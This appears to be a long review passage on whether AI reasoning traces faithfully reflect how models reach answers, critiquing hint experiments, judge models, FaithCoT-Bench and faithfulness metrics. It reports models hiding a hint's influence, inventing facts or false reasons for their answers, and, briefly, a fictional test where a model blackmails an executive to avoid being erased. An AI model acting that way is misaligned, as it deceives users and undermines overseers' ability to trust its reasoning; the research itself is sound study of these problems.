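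Sonnet's stricter label also depends on the hint having changed the answer. If the model would have moved to B without the hint, its report that it also arrived at B may be true, and a trace that credited the professor would be false. The hint experiments can't establish whether the hint changed a single answer, so some of Sonnet's "unfaithful" labels may be wrong even by its own standard.

Changing the classifier also changes which models look honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the combined classifier (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings correlate at 0.67, but with only 12 models the margin of error is wide (0.16 to 0.90). Young collected no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier is closer to a careful reader's judgment.

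Labelers also have to decide which text to read, because reasoning models write a trace and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace acknowledged the hint but the answer omitted it. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A labeler who read the traces would count about 88% of the cases as acknowledging the hint, but one who read the answers would count only 33%.

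Even a trace that mentions the hint may misdescribe how the hint worked. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied cases in which an expert's supposed opinion changed a model's answer from right to wrong. Of the traces they selected, 73% mentioned the expert. The researchers then looked for the influence inside the model by copying activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. None of their seven tests showed that this restored the original answer more in the affected cases than in controls. They conclude that the evidence doesn't justify presenting such traces to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. However, their failure to locate the influence doesn't show that the traces are wrong.

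### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, argues against relying on mentions of the hint. They argue that a trace has to be selective, so one that leaves out a cause can be incomplete without being unfaithful, as long as the steps it does contain were part of the process.

The researchers collected traces that omitted a hint and checked whether the steps in them had affected the answer. They used three hints: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares beside the suggested options. Three small models answered questions from three multiple-choice sets, and two larger models from two of those sets. By the usual standard, about 80% or more of the small models' changed answers had unfaithful traces. For the metadata and black-square hints, nearly all did.

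In the filler-token test, the researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to the original answer. With the professor hint, the answer changed for 531 of the 1,181 traces (45%) that Gemma 3 4B wrote for a set of school science questions. It changed for none of the model's 83 traces for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For the two larger models, the rate ranged from zero, with the metadata hint on StrategyQA, to 72%, for Qwen3-32B with the black-squares hint on the science questions.

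In a second test, the researchers trained the model to unlearn one step of the trace at a time, then asked it for the answer without any trace. They counted the whole trace as faithful if unlearning any single step changed the answer. With the professor hint, 77% of the testable traces from Llama 3.2 3B passed across the three question sets, compared with 27% of Gemma's.

These rates are probably too high. The researchers chose training settings that could change up to 5% of the model's answers to other questions. If forgetting any step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a trace with five steps would have about a 23% chance of passing by accident. The answers in this test had also changed once already in response to a hint, so they may have been easier to change than most.

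The filler-token test also has the opposite problem. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several routes to the same answer. If one fails, another can still produce that answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace. They also warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and that this alone may change the model's behaviour.

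### Would the model mention the hint if it had more chances?

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces for each question. They reasoned that if models leave the hint out only because a trace has to be selective, some of the other traces should mention it. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces leading to the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the metadata and black-squares hints, sampling more traces barely raised the chance for the small models. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the chance with all three hints, most with the professor hint.

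Chance alone would produce much the same contrast between hints that Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence that the rise isn't just luck. In a single run on the science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of its changed answers. If every trace had that chance, a set of 16 would include at least one that acknowledged the professor 95% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁶). For the metadata hint, Gemma's single-run rate was 0.4%, which gives only a 7% chance in 16 tries. The test shows that Gemma can report the professor's influence, but it provides little information about the 83% of traces that didn't.

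The judge model's errors weaken this result further. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 traces by hand, and their judge agreed with 80% of the labels, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. These percentages fit only one set of counts: 5 true positives, 9 false positives, 11 false negatives and 75 true negatives.

| | Judge: acknowledges the hint | Judge: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: acknowledges the hint** | 5 | 11 |
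| **Human: doesn't** | 9 | 75 |

A judge that always answered that the hint wasn't acknowledged would have agreed with 84% of the human labels. Kappa for the real judge is about 0.22. The real judge also wrongly found an acknowledgement in 9 of the 84 traces that had none, or 11%. If it made such errors independently at that rate, it would wrongly find an acknowledgement in at least one of 16 such traces about 84% of the time. It can't have erred that often with the metadata and black-square hints, because their results are flat, but its errors may explain part of the steep rise for the professor hint.

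The judge's errors matter less for the filler-token and unlearning tests. Of the 86 traces it marked as not acknowledging the hint, 11 did acknowledge it, so about 13% of the "omissions" in those tests may have been mislabeled. But when the researchers repeated both tests using only traces with no words from the hint, the results were much the same.

### Do the steps carry the hint's influence?

Their most direct evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act through the steps in the trace, or directly on the answer, because it is still in the prompt when the model answers. The researchers measured each effect by mixing prompts and traces from different runs.

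Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 10% when both the prompt and the trace come from a run without the hint. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Keeping the original prompt but using a trace from a run with the hint raises the probability from 10% to 50%, so the effect through the trace is 40 points.

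With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two of the sets, and the effect through the trace was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. In some cases the steps worked mainly by making the other options less likely.

The hints that models almost never mention worked in different ways. Metadata mostly affected the answer directly, which suggests that the steps often justified an answer copied from the tag. For Qwen3-32B with metadata, the effect through the trace was negative, so its steps made the answer it gave less likely. Black squares mostly affected the answer through the trace. A labeler who looked only for mentions would give both groups the same label.

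Macar and colleagues found that a hint's influence usually builds up gradually within a trace. They regard traces that leave out the hint as real but biased reasoning, and doubt that any single sentence in them could be identified as the lie. They add that most hints don't change the answer at all, which would be odd if models simply followed hints and justified the answer afterward.

Their résumé experiment gives a rough idea of how much influence can pass through the steps. They changed a White man's name to a Black woman's on eight résumés. On average, differences in which arguments appeared in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the name change's effect on the decision to interview. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The analysis was a regression, so it shows that the arguments and decisions shifted together, but not that the arguments caused the decisions.

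All these results are evidence that the steps are more than decoration, but they are weaker evidence that the model reached its answer by following them. A trace written to defend the Hohokam might lead a model that has never seen the hint to the same answer, just as a lawyer who has already chosen a side can write a brief that persuades a judge.

We can partly separate these possibilities by checking whether a trace is sufficient, meaning that it settles the answer, and whether it is necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) requires both of a faithful trace. Gemma's 83 traces on StrategyQA seem to be sufficient to some extent, since its traces there had a measurable effect in the mediation analysis. But they don't seem to have been necessary, because the model gave the hinted answer in all 83 cases without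 them. Such traces fit the picture of the lawyer's brief better than Gemma's traces on the science questions do.

Jia and colleagues add a third requirement, completeness. They call a trace complete if the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer once the trace is known. This rules out a shortcut from the hint to the answer that bypasses the steps, but it doesn't require the trace to mention the hint. If the professor's opinion led a model to focus on maize and squash, and that argument fully determined its answer, the trace would be complete even if it never mentioned the professor.

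They checked their measures on two models, using traces in which a hint had changed the answer. Judge models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. Qwen also scored better on most of the measures, but DeepSeek scored better on one measure of necessity. With only two models, even a useless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking them in the expected order. The check also assumes that acknowledging a hint correlates with reasoning through the trace, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

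### What a reader is entitled to conclude

The best reply to Zaman and Srivastava is that, even if every step in the trace helped cause the answer, the trace doesn't explain why the model chose the Hohokam over the Mississippian. People read explanations to learn why a model gave one answer rather than another, and here the reason was the professor's hint. Because the trace mentions only maize and squash, readers will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

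Leaving out the hint can harm people who use a model for a second opinion. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot a doctor's diagnosis and asks for its opinion. The chatbot agrees and lists the symptoms that fit, so the patient believes that two sources reached the diagnosis independently. If the chatbot agreed because of the doctor's diagnosis, the patient still has only one independent opinion, and the list of symptoms hides this. The patient is misled whether the diagnosis influenced the chatbot directly or by drawing its attention to certain symptoms.

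Anthropic makes a related comparison to a student who gets a note with the answer before an exam. If the student writes out their reasoning without mentioning the note, the examiner may misjudge what the student can do.

Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a faithful explanation must disclose all the critical causes of the answer, but need not describe every internal operation. A hint that reverses the answer is plainly a critical cause. They accept that tests based on whether a trace mentions the hint can exaggerate how common unfaithfulness is, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

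The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave many influences out of their explanations, and that writing them all down might take an enormous number of words. That is a good reason to excuse a model for leaving out many small influences, but not for leaving out a professor's opinion that decided the answer, which it could mention in one sentence.

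The comparison with people may also be too lenient. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard. In important matters, people can check a person's account against documents and records, but users often accept a trace without checking it. Training can deliberately or accidentally teach a model to hide its aims. And researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

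But the reply changes the question from how the trace relates to the model's process to what a reader will infer from it. A trace can mislead by omission even if everything in it is true. It is therefore better to treat "incomplete" and "confabulated" as separate labels. An omission alone shows that the trace is an inadequate explanation. To call the trace confabulated, a labeler also needs evidence that the stated steps didn't produce the answer, or that the trace misstates where the answer came from.

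Barez and colleagues instead class a trace that rationalises a hinted answer as actively misleading, and one that hides an internal shortcut as lossy but not false. One of their examples of a hidden shortcut is the model that added 36 and 59, but its explanation that it carried the 1 is a false statement about its method. The trace about maize and squash, by contrast, may contain no false statement about the model's reasoning.

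### False claims about where an answer came from

Researchers can more easily show that a model's explanation is false when they know the real cause and the model names a different one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included the expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then began the trace with a one-sentence instruction to avoid Einstein, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or for a plausible one (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name). The share of lists with the expected item fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

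The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in only 1.0–17.9% of cases when it was extreme, and in 14.2–70.9% when it was plausible. Otherwise they often invented another reason, such as a wish to represent a range of scientific fields. These answers not only leave out the real cause but also state a false one. However, the models gave them afterward, in reply to a question, and a model that invents a reason then may still have written an accurate trace.

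A trace can also include a stated reason that had little effect on the model's decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. Some traces that ended in blackmail included a statement that the model's survival came first. The researchers regenerated the traces until no sentence with that meaning remained, and the model's decisions barely changed. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers caution that this doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, since a model might act on a motive it doesn't write down. Still, the result suggests labelers shouldn't accept a stated motive as the real one just because it is incriminating.

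*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides the clearest examples of false claims within traces. The study paired each of 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, with a document that gave a wrong answer. Eight model versions had to reason step by step, and 2,263 of their responses adopted the document's wrong answer. An honest trace would cite the document as the source. A trace that attributes the wrong answer to the model's own knowledge misstates the source, and limited space does not excuse that error.

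When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick reported finding a nonexistent village of that name in Nebraska. When another described "Load" as a platform game, the model claimed to confirm that there was a video game with that title. In both cases, it invented a fact that made the document's claim look independently verified.

To count such cases, a program searched for phrases like "I know" or "from my training" within two sentences of the false answer, and flagged a response if it didn't also credit the document. It flagged 15.2% of Llama's 363 responses, or about 55, and 3.6% to 6.2% of the responses from each of the other seven models. A manual review found that about 40% of the flags were mistakes, mostly because the model had used such a phrase while weighing the document's claim. Removing 40% of Llama's flags leaves about 33 responses, or 9%.

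The corrected figure is only a rough estimate because it assumes that the search was wrong about Llama as often as it was overall. Jeripity Venkata calls the raw rates upper bounds, but the search would also miss any model that stated an invented fact without a phrase like "I know". Roughly two-thirds of the 2,263 responses must come from a condition in which the model was told to answer only from the document. Models probably had little reason to claim independent knowledge there, so the rate may be higher when they are free to disagree with the document.

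Applying the same correction to all eight versions leaves about 90 false claims among the 2,263 responses. These would be safer examples of confabulation than traces that only omit a hint, but they are few, and the search selected them by their wording, so a detector could find most of them by looking for "I know".

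## Can human annotators recognise confabulated reasoning by reading it?

Experiments with hints and misleading documents produce labels only for traces in which researchers have planted an influence. If experts could recognise confabulated reasoning by reading it, they could label any trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) is a test set built on this idea.

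Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave step-by-step answers to 378 questions: 100 each on logic, common misconceptions and algebra, and 78 on biomedicine. Two experts in language-model reasoning then read each question, reasoning trace and answer, and labelled the trace faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They worked in three rounds.

1. Each annotator labelled every trace alone, recorded how confident they were, and named the reason and the steps at fault if they thought it unfaithful.
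2. They discussed the traces on which they disagreed or lacked confidence, and drew up a more detailed list of signs from the patterns they had noticed.
3. They checked each other's labels against that list until they agreed, and discarded the traces on which they couldn't.

The annotators sorted unfaithful traces into two categories, each with four signs. In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already settled on. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but don't connect the question to the answer.

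| Category | Sign | What the annotator looks for | Share of category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Selective explanation | Long arguments for the chosen answer, little about the others | 42.0% |
| | Opaque analysis of rejected options | Incomplete or perfunctory reasons for rejecting them | 25.5% |
| | Unsupported confidence | Certainty without enough evidence | 18.1% |
| | Revised conclusions | Earlier steps changed to fit the final answer | 14.4% |
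| Spurious chain | Step skipping | A jump to the conclusion | 47.7% |
| | Weak or irrelevant justification | Steps that have little to do with the options | 26.1% |
| | Unexplained reversal | A claim overturned without a reason | 13.6% |
| | Invalid chain | Mostly incoherent or irrelevant steps | 12.5% |

The paper's breakdown gives the last two shares under other names, but in the same order as its definitions.

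To apply some of these definitions, an annotator would already need to know what they are trying to find out. A revision counts as post-hoc only if the model made it mainly to fit a predetermined answer, but the text doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. The annotator therefore has to guess whether the model was rationalising or correcting a mistake.

The final labels compare with the correctness of the answers as follows.

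| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 605 | 185 | 790 |
| **Wrong answer** | 189 | 204 | 393 |
| **Total** | 794 | 389 | 1,183 |

Shen and colleagues stress that correctness and faithfulness are only weakly correlated (0.286), so the annotators clearly did more than mark wrong answers. Still, they labelled 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct ones. The counts don't show whether models confabulate more when they get a question wrong or annotators are more suspicious of arguments that lead to a wrong answer.

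### What the annotators' agreement measures

Shen and colleagues report a final kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject. The annotators had already discussed their disagreements and dropped the traces they couldn't settle, so these very high values don't measure how well two people agree when working independently.

Suppose two annotators each label 33 of 100 traces unfaithful, with 20 traces in common. They agree on 74 traces, which gives a kappa of about 0.41. They then discuss the other 26, agree on labels for 20 and discard 6. Their kappa on the remaining 94 traces is now 1, but they have learned nothing new about how the model produced any of them.

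If the annotators had settled every dispute before agreement was measured, FaithCoT-Bench's final labels would have a kappa of exactly 1. The reported figures are lower, which suggests that Shen and colleagues measured agreement while some disputes were still open. The kappa from the first round would be more useful, because it would measure how well two experts agree when they label independently.

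Discarding disputed traces also makes a test set easier. Four models answering 378 questions would produce 1,512 traces, but the final counts leave out 329 of them. Some of these were probably unusable outputs. Any that the annotators couldn't agree on were likely to be among the hardest for a detector too.

### Can readers agree and still be wrong?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the traces and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

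They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed part of a trace with one sentence marked, and participants had to pick the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, that had influenced it. As a hint, they could see how the marked sentence would have begun without that influence.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model started on something else. The earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is a natural choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the length from the problem.

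Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with reasoning traces and more time on a question made no measurable difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 10. Guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. For traces from Qwen3-32B, participants averaged 21%, worse than guessing, so their shared expectations seem to have misled them.

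This was a narrow test. Deleting a remark like "let me break this down" may only change the order in which a model mentions things, which has little to do with whether its trace is faithful. The participants also weren't specialists and weren't looking for confabulation. But the result shows how readers can agree without being right. They share expectations about how one thought leads to another, and a model's reasoning may not follow them. FaithCoT-Bench's annotators probably shared even more of these expectations, since they had the same expertise and wrote the list of signs together.

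### Bad reasoning that may be genuine

The annotators' instructions define a trace as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning, even if it contains factual or logical errors. They also list gaps, contradictions and missing steps as evidence of unfaithfulness. These two rules conflict because a missing step is often a logical error. Step skipping, the most common sign in FaithCoT-Bench, may mean that the model left out part of its reasoning or actually jumped to the conclusion.

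One published example concerns a passage about public ceremonies honouring ancestors. The model wrote that the core issue was the need to regulate the ceremonies better, but then chose an answer about promoting traditional culture. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful because of this unexplained leap. The argument is bad and the answer is wrong, but a person could make the same leap in good faith, and the trace contains no evidence that the model reached its answer in some other way.

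In other examples, the label is hard to justify even by the annotators' own criteria. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model traced the word to the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators labelled this "unfaithful", saying the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but none of the steps contradicts another. This looks like an ordinary labelling mistake that remained after all three rounds.

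In another question, the model had to give the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. It correctly chose Goetz, who had shot four young men on the subway, but described an invented incident in which a woman bit a man on a train. The trace gave a false reason for the final choice, but the annotators labelled it unfaithful on the grounds that it gave no reason. The invented incident can fairly be called confabulated, but establishing that requires checking the facts, and the annotators' note doesn't mention the incident.

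Signs such as step skipping may be especially misleading for questions of fact. A model solving an algebra problem can write out its calculation, but one that remembers a fact has no intermediate steps to report. Shen and colleagues found many wrong and unfaithful traces on the questions about common misconceptions (79), and suggest that models invent plausible explanations when they lack knowledge. That may explain many of these traces, but others may look unfaithful only because the model had to present recall as an argument.

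Readers will also miss well-written confabulations. An annotator who follows the instructions consistently has to give identical solutions, such as the two for the swapping puzzle, the same label even if the model had seen the answer before it wrote one of them.

### The case for observable signs

Shen and colleagues argue for labelling traces by the visible clues that confabulation often leaves in them. Users have to decide whether to trust a particular trace, and showing that models are sometimes unfaithful doesn't help them do that. The clues, they argue, can act as "practical substitutes" for the process that produced the trace. The labels also record which steps are at fault, so other researchers can later test them against a model's internals.

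An imperfect sign can still be useful. Suppose that 30% of traces are post-hoc, and that selective explanation appears in 60% of those and 20% of the others. A trace with the sign then has a 56% chance of being post-hoc (0.18 / 0.32), nearly twice the overall rate, which would be a good reason to examine it more closely. But if every trace with the sign were labelled post-hoc, 44% of those labels would be wrong, and 40% of the post-hoc traces would be missed.

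Nobody knows the real percentages for FaithCoT-Bench's signs. Measuring them would require traces whose causes researchers had established another way, and Shen and colleagues leave this to future work. They report some patterns that fit their view. For example, the share of unfaithful traces on the biomedical questions rose from 20% to 74% when the kind of question was unfamiliar. But models also argue badly about unfamiliar subjects, so this pattern doesn't show that the signs detect confabulation.

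Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to identify unfaithful reasoning, although their paper has been cited for the idea that unfaithfulness leaves visible traces. They add that people can't supply labelled examples of faithfulness for training either. That may be too strong if some signs prove reliable, but researchers would have to show this for each sign.

### What the detector results show

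Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods against their labels, including random guessing and perplexity as baselines. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives each method's average F1 over the four subjects and the models it could be used on.

| Method | What it checks | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 0.32 |
| Option shuffling | Does the answer survive a new order of options? | 0.34 |
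| Removing steps | Does the answer change without some steps? | 0.36 |
| Perplexity* | How improbable is the wording? | 0.37 |
| Information gain* | How much does the question help predict the trace? | 0.38 |
| Paraphrasing | Does the answer change if the steps are reworded? | 0.40 |
| Early answering | Does the answer change if the trace stops early? | 0.41 |
| Adding mistakes | Does the answer change after an inserted error? | 0.45 |
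| Answer tracing* | Does the answer become more probable as the trace goes on? | 0.47 |
| Step judge | Does a judge model find each step sound? | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness judge | Does a judge model find the whole trace faithful? | 0.62 |

*Llama and Qwen only. Random guessing averaged 0.40 for these two models, so perplexity and information gain did no better than chance.

Flagging every trace that ends in a wrong answer would give an F1 of 0.52 over all 1,183 traces (204 correct flags out of 393, with 389 traces to find). The comparison with averages is rough, but only the two judges score higher than this.

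The faithfulness judge has an advantage because it does the same task as the annotators. The paper's prompt for judging faithfulness describes post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning in much the same words as the annotators' instructions. A judge that follows this prompt should agree with the annotators even if neither can tell how the model reached its answer. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply these criteria, but weak evidence that it can detect confabulation.

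Five of the other methods at least test what affects the answer, by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Like the filler-token test, they can miss reasoning that affected the answer. When one of these methods disagrees with the annotators, either could be wrong, but FaithCoT-Bench always counts the disagreement as the detector's error.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models write more deceptive traces, because the faithfulness judge's average F1 is 0.72 for Llama and Qwen but only 0.52 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Much of this drop may come from having fewer unfaithful traces to find, which tends to lower F1. The F1 of random guessing also fell, from 0.40 to 0.25. On the logic questions, the judge agreed with the annotators most on GPT-4o mini's traces, with a kappa of 0.59.

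### When the evidence is in the text

People are much better placed to label traces when they can see everything they need. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about images and asked only whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace. In one case, they asked a model where some yellow apples were in a picture and started its trace with a false statement that the apples were at the top. The model continued the trace to the same false conclusion, but then correctly answered "bottom right".

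Eight people labelled 600 such outputs, with three of them independently labelling each one. All three agreed on 554 outputs (92.3%), and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.88. The researchers then compared a judge model, Qwen3-32B, with the majority human label for each output.

| | Judge: inconsistent | Judge: consistent |
|---|---|---|
| **People: inconsistent** | 167 | 8 |
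| **People: consistent** | 41 | 384 |

The judge and the majority agreed on 91.8% of the outputs, for a kappa of 0.81. This equals the lowest kappa reported for FaithCoT-Bench, but it is more meaningful because the judge and the annotators worked separately and anyone can check a disputed label by rereading the output. The judge missed few mismatches, but 41 of the 208 outputs it flagged (a fifth) were consistent according to the majority.

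A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is strong evidence that the answer didn't come from the reasoning as written. A match is much weaker evidence that it did, because a model that copies its answer from a hint will usually write a trace that ends in the same answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that they measure consistency between the two, and that this isn't a complete test of what happened inside the model.

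Readers can also check a trace against a document. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people decide whether each step was supported by the text the model had been given, either directly or by valid deduction. Their test set contains 437 traces with 2,044 steps, chosen because three judge models had disagreed about them. Two pairs of annotators each took a different part of the set. The two people in each pair labelled the steps independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error. The best judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.81 on whether a step was supported.

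Almost half of the traces with an unsupported step (49.5%) still reached the right answer, so these labels reveal problems that grading the answer would miss. But an unsupported step may still accurately describe how the model reasoned. One question asked for the main airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. The model wrote that the team came from Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly named Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The annotators marked the step about Bromma as unsupported because the documents didn't say where Bromma was. The model had apparently used its own knowledge of Bromma's location, which was correct and probably helped it reach the answer.

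Pham and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness to a document from faithfulness to the model's process. An explanation could also be faithful to the document but not to the process, for example if a model took its answer from a hint and then supported it with accurate quotations from the document.

The table compares these labels by the evidence they require.

| Label | Evidence needed | Can a reader supply it? |
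|---|---|---|
| The trace mentions a planted hint | The trace | Yes |
| The answer contradicts the trace's conclusion | The trace and the answer | Yes |
| A document doesn't support a step | The step and the document | Yes |
| The argument skips a step or ignores an option | The question and the trace | Yes, as a fault in the argument |
| The model settled on its answer before writing the steps | The model's internals or further runs | No |
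| The stated steps produced the answer | The model's internals or further runs | No |

Readers can therefore identify some confabulated outputs with confidence, such as those whose answer contradicts the reasoning, but they can't confirm that an output is genuinely reasoned. This is a serious problem for a test set, which needs reliable examples of both. Some of the 794 traces that FaithCoT-Bench labels faithful may be confabulations with no visible faults, and a detector that correctly flagged them would get a lower score.

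## Can the real cause of an answer be known in advance or read from the model's internals?

A labeller needs evidence that a trace's steps produced the answer before calling it genuine, and the text can't provide that evidence. Some researchers give a model a known reason for its answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Others look for the cause inside the model by tracing or measuring its activity as it answers.

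### The same answer for two different reasons

Suppose researchers alter one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the first should do so because of Berlin and the second because of London. An explanation that cites one of these cities is therefore faithful for only one copy.

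Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use such pairs to test faithfulness metrics, procedures for scoring how faithful an explanation is. They use a metric to score both explanations for one of the two models. The metric passes if the faithful explanation gets the higher score. Its causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which it passes, and choosing at random would give 0.5.

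The pairs come from four tasks. In the counting task, for example, a model has to count how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is two. A model that classifies countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture would also answer two, but its explanation should list different items.

The researchers tested seven metrics on two small models. Four metrics alter the explanation and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. A large change counts as a sign of faithfulness, except with paraphrasing, since rewording a step shouldn't affect a model that relies on the step's meaning. Another metric, CC-SHAP, measures whether the same words in the prompt influence both the answer and the explanation. Each cell below lists the score for Qwen2.5-7B first, then the score for Gemma 2 9B.

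| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the explanation short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
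| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 in all eight tests, and the margin was statistically clear in five. Replacing the explanation with dots worked well for Qwen on fact-checking but did much worse than chance for Gemma on the same questions. No metric clearly beat chance on questions that required several facts, but that set had only 200 examples, so a metric would have needed a score of about 0.57 to do so.

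Some of these metrics also agreed poorly with FaithCoT-Bench's annotators. Annotator error could explain that, but the metrics also failed here, where the labels come from an edit, which suggests that problems with the metrics caused at least part of the disagreement.

The other two metrics scored between 0 and 0.08, far below the level of guessing. They can give only two or three different scores, so they often score both explanations the same, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots test to a yes-or-no verdict, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.008. They conclude that graded scores are better. If ties counted as half a pass, as they do in AUROC, the yes-or-no version would probably have scored close to 0.5.

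The accuracy of the labels also depends on whether the edits worked. In the main tests, the researchers edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt. They checked whether the edited model predicted the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because those edits contradicted very well-known facts. The analogy explanations labelled faithful may therefore not be faithful, so CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma on that task is hard to interpret.

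Passing the check is also only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A model whose prompt says that Berlin is the capital will assign high probability to a sentence about Berlin whether or not it used that fact to answer. The label "unfaithful" is more reliable, because a model whose prompt mentions only Berlin is unlikely to have answered "No" because of London.

An edit can also have too little or too much effect. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their method relies on edits carrying over to new wordings and to longer reasoning. An edit might change the model's answers to other questions, such as what the capital of Germany is, and then the two copies would differ in more than the planted reason.

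The researchers wrote most of the explanations in these tests themselves, to match the edits. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for the analogy and counting tasks, it often left out the edited fact. Such an explanation might fit both copies equally well, so the edit no longer determines its label.

### Preferences with known weights

Many decisions depend on several considerations at once. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted causes of this kind in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by training them to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. For example, the choice for Macbeth was always between condos, and the choice for Thor was always between refrigerators.

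Each person had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The person chose the option with the higher score, Σ *wᵢoᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of an attribute and *oᵢ* is the option's value on it. For example, if Macbeth's weights were −40 for floor area and 70 for ceiling height, he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. The models were trained on 50 choices by each person but were not given the weights.

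The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each person and used a logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights matched the intended ones well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, reported weights with almost no relation to those in use (0.10 and −0.01).

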